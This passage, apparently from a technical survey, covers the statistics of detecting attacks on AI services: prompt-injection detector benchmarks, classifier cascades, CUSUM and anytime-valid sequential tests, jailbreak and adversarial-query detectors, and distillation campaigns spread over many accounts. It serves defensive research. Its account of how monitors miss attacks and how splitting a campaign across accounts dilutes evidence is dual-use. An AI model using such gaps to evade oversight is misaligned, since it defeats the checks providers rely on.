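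| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms | Misses at a probability of 0.5 | False alarms at a probability of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 judge | 0.897 | 8.4% | 17.1% | 13.0% |
| Jev | 0.871 | 12.5% | 64.9% | 4.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.757 | 1.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.714 | 0.9% | 90.8% | 14.3% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the smaller Prompt Guard detected slightly fewer attacks than random alarms would. The judge had the highest AUROC, but Jev detected more attacks at this false-alarm rate. Detection rates at 1% were also low in Liu's comparison of fifteen detectors.

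Lan and colleagues then recalibrated the Prompt Guard probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant T fitted on separate data. A T above 1 moves all probabilities towards 0.5 without changing their order or moving any across 0.5. Among the 39,119 attacks that the larger Prompt Guard missed, the average probability of attack rose from 1% to 29%, but the model still missed all of them.

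A service can also use a detector to allow inputs with a low probability of attack, block those with a high one, and send the rest to a reviewer. Using GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, the researchers widened the range of probabilities sent for review until the whole system missed at most 1% of attacks. They had to send GPT-5.5 91.9% of inputs with the larger Prompt Guard, 92.5% with the smaller one and 92.6% with Jev. The average input then took almost four seconds, compared with less than 0.2 seconds for any of the three detectors alone.

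Even then, the systems blocked between 41% and 46% of harmless inputs, largely because of the reviewer's threshold, which the researchers had chosen to avoid misses. On the calibration data, that threshold missed no attacks but flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs, so deferring to the reviewer could not make up for a weak first stage.

The test set is very different from live traffic because 88.2% of its examples are attacks. At that rate, a perfectly calibrated 90% probability of attack corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. For the chat service, where one request in 10,000 is an attack, the same evidence would give a 0.012% probability of attack.

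The mixture also distorts the average penalty per input. Lan and colleagues used illustrative penalties of 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a miss and 0.5 for a review, which gave their three systems an average of 1.35 to 1.39 per input. Blocking every input would have averaged 0.12, because so few were harmless. With these penalties and no reviewer, the best threshold is a likelihood ratio of 0.0013, compared with about 100 for the chat service.

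The detection and false-alarm rates don't depend on the share of attacks, but they depend on which examples represent each class. BIPIA supplied 86% of the attacks and 53 of the 5,630 harmless inputs. Nearly all the other harmless inputs came from a benchmark that includes deliberately difficult ones. A detector might do better on everyday traffic, so the results are stronger evidence against trusting a default threshold than against any particular model.

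### Operating points in production

Production systems use deferral more successfully by giving the two stages different roles. The first stage uses little compute and checks every input, with a threshold low enough to catch most attacks. Its false alarms only lead to a second check, so it can raise many. The second stage uses more compute, checks only the inputs the first stage flags, and must raise few false alarms.

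Suppose the chat service's first stage uses the score s and passes on the top 5.5% of ordinary requests. The second stage computes an independent score t, with the same two bell curves, for each request passed on, and raises an alarm only when s + t exceeds the threshold for 0.1% false alarms. This catches 36% of attacks, compared with 14% using s alone and 40% if t were computed for every request. The first stage passes on only 66% of attacks, so no second stage can catch more than that.

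Cunningham and colleagues built two such cascades for Claude. In the earlier one, they set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks in their red-team data, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. They set the second threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The first-stage model cost a third as much per input as the second-stage model, but it accounted for 77% of the cascade's cost because it processed all the traffic.

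A linear probe, which takes almost no compute to run, then replaced the first stage. For exchanges that the probe passes to the classifier, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's log-odds plus 0.45 times the classifier's, which resembles adding log-likelihood ratios. The combination caught more attacks than either model alone because the two make fairly different errors.

| System | Computing cost relative to the old system | Production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found by testers |
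|---|---|---|---|
| Old system (separate filters for prompt and answer) | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The last system ran on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, meaning it scored traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries, so more than 99% of the escalated queries would still have received an answer.

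The 0.05% is the share of all queries that were flagged, so it only approximates α. It is fairer to compare it with the table's 0.073%, the refusal rate of the researchers' own version of the old design, than with the 0.38% in the original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper. Much of the apparent improvement from 0.38% to 0.05% must come from changes other than the new design, probably including different thresholds.

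The first two systems in the table also show that a calibration set can differ from live traffic. Both had thresholds meant to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production queries. The mismatch reduced refusals in this case, but it may also have caused the systems to miss some attacks.

Google's published method is closer to the Bayesian approach. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold to minimize a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on unrelated traffic, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. If only the first two mattered, the best threshold would be a likelihood ratio of 50/5 = 10. With one attack in 10,000 requests, this threshold is right if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

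Because cybersecurity questions have a low weight, security professionals bear more of the errors. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of unrelated short prompts but 6.7% of harmless short questions about security. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 42.5% of those that another model had rewritten as stories to hide their purpose. These rates come from test sets, and the probe could flag a quite different share of live Gemini traffic.

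Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade with two thresholds. The probe classified prompts with very low or very high scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. The error bars were wide, so the cost saving is much more certain than the reduction in error. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, never refuses a query on its own.

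In OpenAI's biology monitor, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a fast first stage checks only whether content is related to biology. A classifier that uses more compute then examines any biology-related content. A topic filter of this kind will escalate a biology student's homework as readily as an attack, but to evade it an attacker has to hide the subject of a request, not just its harmful intent.

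## Accumulating evidence over a conversation or an account

Some attacks leave only weak evidence in each request. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of normal requests and 10% of an attacker's. A single flag is weak evidence, and the monitor misses nine attack requests in ten. But fewer than one normal account in 80,000 would collect five or more flags in its first 30 requests, so the flags together can be strong evidence. The service needs a rule for adding them up and for deciding when there is enough evidence.

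### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed such a rule in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. After each request, the service adds that request's log-likelihood ratio to a running total. It raises an alarm if the total reaches an upper boundary, accepts the account as normal if the total reaches a lower boundary, and otherwise waits for the next request. If α is the false-alarm rate it will allow and β the miss rate, Wald's boundaries are

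upper = ln((1 − β)/α), lower = ln(β/(1 − α)).

In the example, a flagged request adds ln(10%/1%) = 2.30, and an unflagged request adds ln(90%/99%) = −0.095. With α = 0.1% and β = 5%, the boundaries are 6.86 and −2.99. Any sequence of requests that reaches the upper boundary is at least 950 times as probable under attack as in normal use. These sequences have a total probability of about 95% under attack, so their total probability in normal use is at most about 95%/950 = 0.1%.

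The average number of requests the test needs is roughly the average final total divided by the average change per request. Under attack, the total rises by an average of 0.1 × 2.30 − 0.9 × 0.095 = 0.1445 per request, which is the relative entropy D(p1‖p0). It ends at 6.86 in 95% of cases and at −2.99 in the other 5%, for an average of 6.36, so a decision takes about 6.36/0.1445 = 44 requests. In normal use, the total falls by an average of 0.0713 per request and nearly always ends at −2.99, so a decision takes about 42 requests. A fixed-length test that raises an alarm when the monitor flags six or more requests would need 103 requests to achieve the same error rates.

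These averages don't account for overshoot, the amount by which the total passes a boundary. Each flag adds 2.30 to the total, so the total usually jumps past the upper boundary instead of landing on it. An account triggers an alarm if its first three requests are all flagged, but if any of them is not, the alarm takes at least four flags. Overshoot makes the true false-alarm rate lower than 0.1%. The steps toward the lower boundary are small, and an account with no flags is cleared at its 32nd request.

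Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average, either in normal use or under attack. Their proof assumes that the observations are drawn independently from one of two known distributions.

Jaeyeon Jung and colleagues applied Wald's test to network security in 2004. A port scanner tries many network addresses in search of machines to attack, and most of its attempts fail, whereas ordinary visitors mostly contact addresses that answer. If 80% of ordinary visitors' attempts succeed and only 20% of a scanner's do, each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4, and four failures in a row multiply it by 256. In practice, their detector identified a scanner after only four or five of its connection attempts.

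### When the attack starts partway through

Wald's test assumes that an account is either normal or hostile from its first request. But someone may steal a customer's account, or a conversation may turn into a jailbreak at its twentieth message. If the service kept adding log-likelihood ratios, 1,000 normal requests would bring the total to about −71, and an attack that started then would run for about 540 requests before the total reached the alarm threshold of 6.86.

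CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero. E. S. Page published the method in 1954. If ℓ_t is the log-likelihood ratio of request t, the total is

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ℓ_t), starting from W_0 = 0,

and the service raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold h. Resetting to zero discards the evidence that the account used to be normal, which is irrelevant if an attack has just begun.

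CUSUM has no fixed false-alarm rate per account, because a normal account that stays long enough will eventually cause an alarm. The usual measure is the average number of normal requests before a false alarm. Each time a normal account's total starts from zero, it has a probability of at most e^−h of reaching h before it returns to zero, so this average is at least e^h. The detection delay, which is the average number of attack requests before the alarm, is roughly h divided by the relative entropy. With h = 9.21, the average is at least 10,000 normal requests before a false alarm, and the detection delay is about 64 requests. Multiplying that minimum of 10,000 by ten adds 2.30 to h and about 16 requests to the delay.

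Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM has nearly the smallest possible worst-case detection delay when false alarms must be very rare. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that this delay is exactly the smallest possible for any required average time to a false alarm. The worst case is taken over every possible start of the attack and all possible observations before it. Both results assume that observations are independent, that their distribution changes abruptly from a known p0 to a known p1, and that CUSUM adds the true log-likelihood ratio at each step.

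### Three detectors that use CUSUM

Three detectors published in 2026 apply Page's recursion to language models. They add up evidence over the turns of a conversation, the tokens of a prompt, or the tokens of an answer.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for jailbreaks that develop over several turns. Before the model answers, a small network reads the model's activations for the conversation so far and produces a risk score r between 0 and 1. The detector converts r to log-odds, subtracts κ, the average log-odds in benign conversations, and adds the result to a CUSUM total. It raises an alarm if the total reaches a threshold. If the total is high but still below the threshold, a second network simulates eight continuations with attack messages and eight with benign messages, each three turns long. A large gap between the two groups also triggers an alarm.

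On three collections of multi-turn jailbreaks against Qwen2.5-7B, SafeDream detected 89% to 92% of attacks and raised false alarms on 6.6% to 8.0% of benign conversations. On average, it raised the alarm 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied. The best alternative, a version of the model with extra safety training, refused 0.31 to 0.55 turns before that point. This timing depends on the definition of compliance, which required two of three classifiers to judge an answer harmful. If one classifier was enough, SafeDream's alarm came 1.5 turns after the model complied on the main collection. The false-alarm rate is also high for live use. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, only about 1% of alarms would be real.

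When Yan and colleagues removed CUSUM, false alarms on the main collection rose from 7.9% to 13.8%, but detection also rose, from 88.7% to 93.8%, and alarms came earlier. Lowering a threshold could have a similar effect, so the experiment doesn't show whether accumulating evidence detects more attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look within a single prompt for the point where an automated attack has attached a suffix. Their signal is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, which is high when many tokens are plausible. They standardize it using the median and spread of the entropies in the service's own system prompt, the fixed instructions that precede every request. If Z_t is the standardized entropy, the total is

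W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t − k), with k = 0 in the main tests.

The detector was tested on 1,012 attacks from five methods and 1,012 harmless prompts, chosen so that perplexity could not separate the two groups. Across six open models, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. Of the prompts that caused an alarm on the smaller Llama 2 model, 79.6% were attacks in which the alarm fell inside the suffix, and the rest were harmless. That share and the F1 score of 0.82 imply that the detector flagged roughly a fifth of the harmless prompts.

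This study gives better evidence that accumulation itself is useful. On the smaller Llama 2 model, CUSUM raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.82 compared with using the single highest entropy. When the signal was each token's improbability instead, CUSUM raised F1 from 0.73 to 0.87. The advantage may not extend to new attacks. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues left one attack method out while setting the threshold and then tested on it, CUSUM with k = 0 had slightly lower average F1 scores than the best perplexity windows.

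Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, examine the model's reasoning after it has answered. In the attacks they study, someone plants a trigger and examples of faulty reasoning in the prompt or the system instructions, which lead the model through plausible steps to a wrong answer. For each token of the answer, the detector computes

s_t = ln(probability of the token with the prompt) − ln(probability without the prompt),

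where both probabilities take the earlier part of the answer into account. It skips the first ten tokens, then adds s_t − 2 to a CUSUM total and raises an alarm above 8.5. A token therefore adds evidence only if the prompt makes it more than e² = 7.4 times as probable.

On two models with 8 billion parameters, STAR's AUROC was about 0.99 or higher for every attack and dataset. On two larger models it was usually above 0.9 but fell as low as 0.75. STAR's fixed threshold worked less consistently than its ranking. For one attack on arithmetic problems, STAR had an AUROC of 0.98 on Qwen3 32B, but its F1 score at the fixed threshold was only 0.44. Computing STAR's score took 0.21 seconds per answer on the smaller Llama model, compared with 8.95 seconds for a detector that removes words one by one and measures the change in perplexity.

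### Why CUSUM's optimality does not carry over

Yan and colleagues cite Moustakides's theorem in support of their detector. Alshaalan and Rodrigues state that the theorem's guarantee does not extend to their own detector, because entropy is not a log-likelihood ratio and successive tokens are strongly dependent. The same caution applies to all three detectors.

The most important difference between SafeDream and a true CUSUM is how the total behaves in normal use. The average log-likelihood ratio is then −D(p0‖p1), which is negative whenever the two distributions differ, so a true CUSUM total keeps returning to zero. SafeDream subtracts the benign average instead, so its average step is exactly zero. With no downward drift, a benign conversation's total fluctuates above the floor at zero, and its typical height grows with the square root of the number of turns.

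The bell-curve example, with scores that follow N(0,1) in normal use and N(2,1) under attack, shows how much this matters. The log-likelihood ratio is 2(s − 1), so a true CUSUM in effect subtracts 1 from each score, the midpoint between the two averages. A detector that subtracts the benign average subtracts 0. Standard approximations give these delays when the attack begins with the total at zero:

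| Average requests before a false alarm | Delay with the true log-likelihood ratio | Delay with the benign average subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.3 requests | 16 requests |
| 10,000 | 4.5 requests | 50 requests |
| 100,000 | 5.6 requests | 158 requests |

Raising the threshold by a fixed amount multiplies the time to a false alarm when the test uses the true likelihood ratio. Without the downward drift, that time grows only with the square of the threshold, so keeping false alarms rare requires a very high threshold, which delays detection.

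The difference also affects false alarms when conversations vary in length. Suppose the service sets each detector's threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate in conversations of ten requests. The rate rises to about 6% for 50 requests and 11% for 100 with the true ratio, but to about 42% and 73% with the benign average subtracted. SafeDream's main test would hardly show this, because its conversations averaged around five turns.

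SafeDream has another problem, which a larger κ would not solve. Its risk score at each turn already reflects the whole conversation so far. If the score were the true probability of an attack given that conversation, its log-odds would include all the evidence from earlier turns, and summing them across turns would count the first turn again at every later turn. The correct amount to add at each turn would be the *change* in log-odds since the previous turn.

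The performance of the other two detectors depends on how well their constants suit the traffic. In the entropy detector, the score drifts downward on harmless prompts only if their average entropy is below that of the system prompt. Setting k to −0.5 improved F1 on all six models, but it also makes each token of average entropy add half a unit to the score, so a long enough harmless prompt would cross any threshold. If the attack prompts were longer than the harmless ones, part of the improvement may come from their length.

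STAR's log-ratio compares an answer that depends on the prompt with one that does not, but harmless answers also depend on their prompts. Its average in normal use is therefore a relative entropy, which cannot be negative. Subtracting 2 makes the statistic drift downward only where the prompt raises the answer's log-probability by less than 2 per token on average. This increase varies between models and tasks, which may explain why one fixed threshold worked so unevenly.

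These detectors can still be useful, but CUSUM's guarantees would be more likely to hold for a detector that estimated the log-likelihood ratio of each new turn given the turns before it.

### Tests that are valid at any stopping time

A provider that closes accounts after an alarm may want to limit the chance that a normal customer is *ever* flagged. If 100,000 customers each send 100 requests a day, a CUSUM that averages 10,000 requests between false alarms would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. Repeating a fixed-sample test after each request doesn't limit that chance either.

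A running likelihood ratio avoids this problem. Start at 1 and multiply by the likelihood ratio of each new request. In normal use, the average multiplier in the flag example is

0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (0.90/0.99) = 1,

so the expected value of the product stays at 1. Now suppose the service stops watching an account as soon as its product reaches 1/α. The expected value at that point is still at most 1. If a share q of normal accounts ever reached 1/α, they alone would contribute at least q/α to it, so q can be at most α. This is Ville's inequality, and it holds however long the service watches and however often it looks.

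With α = 0.1%, the service raises an alarm when the product reaches 1,000, or a log total of 6.91. An attack that starts with the account's first request takes about 48 requests to detect, ignoring overshoot. Wald's test takes 44 to reach a decision, but with this method the service never has to declare an account safe and stop watching it.

The guarantee also holds for a mixture ratio, because a weighted average of several such products still has an expected value of 1. Suppose the monitor flags only 3% of an attacker's requests. A test designed for a 10% flag rate would lose 0.023 per request on average and would probably never raise an alarm. Its total drifts downward for any attacker whose flag rate is below about 4%. If the service gives equal weight to a product designed for 3% and one designed for 10%, it can expect to detect the attacker with a 3% flag rate after about 580 requests,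 and one with a 10% flag rate only about five requests later than before.

Averaging over starting times works in the same way. A service could give a weight of 1/(j(j + 1)) to the possibility that the attack begins at request j, since these weights add up to 1. An attack that starts after 1,000 normal requests then takes about 143 requests to detect, instead of about 540 with the plain product. The weight for that starting time is about one in a million, so the evidence has to be about a million times stronger than if the service had known the starting time.

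Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, uses a mixture of this kind to monitor software agents. After each task, the monitor records whether the agent violated a security goal. It averages the likelihood ratios for many possible violation rates, spaced evenly between a reference rate p0 and 100%, and permanently stops the agent when the average reaches 1/α. The tasks need not be independent. If the chance of a violation on each task is at most p0, whatever happened on earlier tasks, then the probability of stopping an agent that is not under attack is at most α.

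The paper compares this monitor with one designed for a single violation rate. In 48 simulated deployments of up to 24 tasks each, an attacking program could see the monitor's rule and current score. It caused an average of 12.00 violations without a monitor, 4.71 with the single-rate monitor and 3.81 with the mixture. Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 deployments without an attack. Part of the reduction in violations comes from ending deployments early, since the mixture monitor cut the average number of tasks from 24 to about 12. The mixture monitor needs reliable reports of violations, so its evidence arrives only after some harm has occurred.

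Singh's guarantee requires a p0 at least as high as the true normal rate, but a provider usually has to estimate that rate. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, show how to account for the uncertainty of such an estimate in the guarantee. Their monitor tests for a rise in a deployed model's average error, whether or not an attack caused it. It calculates an upper limit on the error rate in normal use and a lower limit on the average error since deployment, the latter valid at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. If the upper and lower limits fail with probabilities of at most δ_S and δ_T, respectively, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T.

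An upper limit on the rate of a rare event can be very cautious. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple method that Zhang and colleagues describe, adds √(ln(1/δ_S)/(2n)) to the rate observed in n calibration examples. With 10,000 examples and δ_S = 0.05%, an observed flag rate of 1% would give an upper limit of 2.9%, which would make the monitor slow to notice weak attacks. Zhang and colleagues use a tighter method for their own monitor. They also make better use of scarce human labels by having a model label many more examples and using the human-labelled ones to correct its average error. Because the monitor averages over the whole time since deployment, a long period of good results can delay it in detecting a later change.

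### When requests depend on one another

Adding log-likelihood ratios treats each request as independent evidence. Suppose the monitor still flags 1% of normal requests, but its flags come in bursts because people ask several questions about the same subject. After a flagged request, the next one has a 50% chance of being flagged. After an unflagged request, the chance is about 0.5%.

The CUSUM with a threshold of 9.21 raises an alarm after any four flags in a row. If flags are independent, the chance that four in a row start at any given request is one in 100 million. If they come in bursts, a run of flags begins about once every 200 requests, and one run in eight reaches four flags. The service therefore averages at least one false alarm every 1,600 normal requests, compared with a planned maximum of one every 10,000.

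The correct total uses the probability of each request given the ones before it. If the attacker's flags are independent, the first flag in a run has a likelihood ratio of 10%/0.5%, or about 20, and adds 3.0. Each further flag in the run has a ratio of 10%/50%, or 0.2, and subtracts 1.6, because repeated flags are more typical of normal users in this example. A provider can estimate these probabilities only from complete conversations or account histories, because a random sample of single requests doesn't show which request followed which.

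Lasting differences between customers also make requests dependent. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of all normal requests but 5% of those from a security consultancy. The consultancy's log total then rises by an average of 0.025 per request and will almost certainly reach the alarm threshold of 6.91 eventually, typically after about 280 requests. The any-time guarantee doesn't cover this customer, because its chance of a flag is above 1% at every step. A test of single requests would only have a higher false-alarm rate for this group, whereas a sequential test adds up the small difference until it raises an alarm. The service can avoid this by using a separate p0 for such customers, but attackers may then pose as security consultants.

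### Comparing an account's queries with one another

Dependence between queries can also reveal an attack. An attacker who wants an adversarial example but has no access to an image classifier's internals often submits thousands of slightly different versions of one image, using each answer to choose the next. Such a series is very unusual, even though any single query in it looks harmless.

In 2019, Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed a detector for attacks that send a series of nearly identical images. It reduces each image to a short list of numbers and checks whether an account's new query is unusually close to its earlier ones. Blacklight, a later system, compares small pieces of each query with a database of pieces from past queries. These detectors can wrongly flag a security camera, because successive pictures of the same scene are also nearly identical.

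Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, add a second test to separate the two. The first stage groups queries that share similar regions. It keeps part of the comparison random and secret, so an attacker cannot easily work out which changes would make a query look new. Once a group contains at least 15 queries, the second stage tracks, across the group, the probability of the class that the model predicted for the first query. During an attack, this probability tends to change steadily because each query builds on earlier answers.

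The second stage looks for such a pattern with the Ljung–Box test, which computes

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ r_k²/(n − k), summed over k from 1 to m.

Here n is the number of queries, r_k is the correlation between probabilities k queries apart, and m is the largest gap considered. The detector flags the group if independent values would produce a Q at least that large less than 2.5% of the time. The detector does not use a likelihood-ratio test, because it specifies no distribution for attacks. It would also react to a harmless series that changes gradually, such as pictures of a street at dusk.

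Lee and colleagues mixed the first 50 queries of an attack into a stream of 5,000 unrelated images and 2,000 camera stills. They repeated this with five attack methods on two image collections:

| Detector | Detection, CIFAR-10 | False alarms, CIFAR-10 | Detection, ImageNet | False alarms, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
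| Two-stage detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The figures are averages over the five attack methods, and against one method the two-stage detector's false-alarm rate on ImageNet was 9%. It identified attacks after about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. If the 6% is a share of harmless queries, the detector would raise about 420 false alarms in a stream with only 50 attack queries. A provider might therefore use such a detector to select accounts for review but not to block them automatically.

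The camera stills in this stream were in random order, which removes any gradual change. In a separate test with stills in their original order, the detector flagged none of 100 harmless sequences, but with so few sequences the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%.

Longer sequences may cause more false alarms because the 2.5% limit applies to a single Ljung–Box test, and the detector can test a group again whenever another similar query arrives. A camera that sends pictures all day would give the detector thousands of chances to raise a false alarm.

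## Detecting a campaign spread over many accounts

An attacker can defeat a test on one account's history by spreading queries over thousands of accounts. Model providers say this already happens. In the cases they describe, the aim is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation is a standard technique, but doing it without the permission of the model's owner is a form of model extraction.

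### Reported campaigns

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Hundreds of accounts sent variations of one harmless-looking request tens of thousands of times, asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give well-reasoned conclusions. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

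A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), contains further allegations. The last column is an average worked out from the other figures:

| Alleged operator and period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 850 |
| Zhipu, 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
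| Moonshot, 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

A volume limit might catch the first two campaigns, but six exchanges a day is ordinary use. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's traffic also consisted of real requests from its own customers, which it secretly forwarded to Claude.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google says its systems recognized the attack in real time, but does not say how many accounts sent the prompts.

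Anthropic traced the campaigns in its first report mainly through internet addresses, request metadata and other signs of shared infrastructure. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. A careful attacker may remove these signs, leaving the provider with only the queries.

### Dilution

Splitting a campaign across many accounts weakens the evidence in each one. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) measures how strongly a set of queries concentrates on particular topics, on a scale where independent ordinary queries score 1. If a campaign scores S and the attacker divides its queries at random among K accounts, each account scores about 1 + (S − 1)/K. For example, if a campaign that scores 26 is split among 50 accounts, each scores about 1.5. A service with many accounts also needs a stricter threshold for each one to limit false alarms.

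The likelihood ratio shows how much better a test on the whole population could do. Suppose the chat service reduces each account's week to one score, which follows N(0,1) for an ordinary account and N(1,1) for a colluder, an account that belongs to the campaign. Under H1, each account is a colluder with a small probability ε, independently of the others. If L(xᵢ) is the likelihood ratio for account i alone, the ratio for the whole population is

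Π (1 + ε · (L(xᵢ) − 1)), multiplied over all accounts.

Suppose any given account has a 1% chance of being part of the campaign (ε = 1%). An account whose score is 20 times as probable for a colluder as for an ordinary user then multiplies the total by only 0.99 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.19.

For small ε, the relative entropy per account is about ½ε²V, where V is the variance of L among ordinary accounts (1.72 in this example). Halving the share of colluders therefore cuts the evidence per account to a quarter. If K colluders hide among A accounts, the total evidence is about K²V/(2A), so it shrinks as the number of ordinary accounts grows. With 50 colluders and a 1% chance of a false alarm in the whole population, the approximate detection rates are:

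| Accounts | Share of colluders | Alarm if any one account scores very high | Likelihood ratio for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 16% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 4% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 1.4% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 1.1% | 2% |

If the service knew which 50 accounts to examine, it could add up their scores and catch the campaign almost every time, however many accounts there were in total. Most of the loss in detection power comes from not knowing which accounts belong to the campaign.

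The product above is easy to compute once ε and p1 are known, because each account contributes one factor. But it leaves out a valuable clue, which is that colluders' queries resemble one another. To use that clue, the service has to consider accounts jointly. If x_G stands for the data from a group G of K accounts, and the other accounts are independent of the group, the likelihood ratio becomes

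the average of p1(x_G)/p0(x_G) over every possible group G.

The service cannot compute this average directly, because there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 accounts from 1,000. It also does not know K or what the campaign is asking about. p0 must now describe how ordinary accounts resemble one another, which is much harder to estimate than the distribution of one account's score.

### Tests that do not identify the members

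Higher criticism, which David Donoho and Jiashun Jin analysed in 2004, looks for a small excess of unusual accounts. The service computes a p-value for each of its A accounts. For each cutoff t, it compares N(t), the number of p-values at or below t, with the At that it would expect in normal use:

HC = the largest value, over all t, of (N(t) − At)/√(At(1 − t)).

Among 10,000 ordinary accounts, about 100 should have a p-value of 1% or less, and the standard deviation of that count is about 10. If 150 do, the excess is five standard deviations, even though no single account stands out. For independent, normally distributed scores, Donoho and Jin showed that in very large populations higher criticism succeeds wherever the likelihood-ratio test does, and using it doesn't require knowing ε or the size of the shift.

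Higher criticism still requires at least some colluders to look slightly unusual on their own. In Khilar's first experiments, where each colluder sent about as many queries as a typical user, higher criticism caught at most 1% of campaigns. It also raised false alarms 7.5% of the time, although its threshold was meant to give 1%.

A two-sample test ignores accounts and asks whether all the queries in a window of traffic come from the same distribution as past queries. One such test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let k measure the similarity of two queries, from near 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for identical ones. If x and x′ are different queries from the window, and y and y′ are different queries from past traffic, then

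MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y).

When both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel except for chance variation. When the window contains a campaign, its queries tend to resemble each other more than they resemble past traffic, so the result is positive. The test needs no estimate of p1.

Mixing the campaign's queries with ordinary traffic weakens this test too. If a share ρ of the window's queries belongs to the campaign, the true MMD² is ρ² times its value for pure campaign traffic, so a 5% share reduces it to 1/400 of that value. The chance variation in the estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of queries, so a window four times as large can reveal a campaign with about half the share.

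Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested MMD on windows of 1,500 queries. They converted each query to a vector with a sentence encoder and compared each window with 20 samples of past benign traffic. They set the threshold by comparing benign traffic with itself. Across 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic, the test caught 59.0% of windows in which 5% of queries came from the attacker, 93.7% when the attacker's share was 10%, and all windows when it was 25% or more. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance caught more at 5% (70.5%), but it raised false alarms on 14.2% of benign windows, compared with 0.3% for MMD.

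The threshold was the 95th percentile of the benign comparisons, so the expected false-alarm rate was about 5%. The observed rate was lower, probably because each new window's score averages 20 comparisons and so varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. The benign test windows also came from the same datasets as the reference traffic, so there was no drift. Much of that traffic came from single-purpose datasets, such as film reviews or news stories, and real customers' requests are more varied. When Khilar applied an MMD test to months of real chat traffic, using a threshold meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate, the actual rate was 11.6%.

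*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the same idea to a model's internal activations to detect jailbreaks. Like the test of Liu and colleagues, it needs only attack-free reference traffic. MMD gives one number for the window, but this test also identifies the features of the activations on which the window differs from the reference, which could help an analyst understand an alarm. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. Its features also separated jailbreaks that state the request directly from those that surround it with other text.

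These results do not show which of the two tests is better at finding extraction campaigns, because one was tested on extraction and the other on jailbreaks. With either test, the service still has to work out which accounts caused the alarm.

### Finding accounts that move together

Another approach is to look for groups of related requests. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) is designed to detect harmful tasks that an attacker has split into fragments. It stores each request with earlier requests of similar meaning and adds up the k highest suspicion scores in each cluster. If the total exceeds a threshold, it flags the cluster, and in rare cases a second monitor reads the suspicious transcripts to judge whether they belong to one attack.

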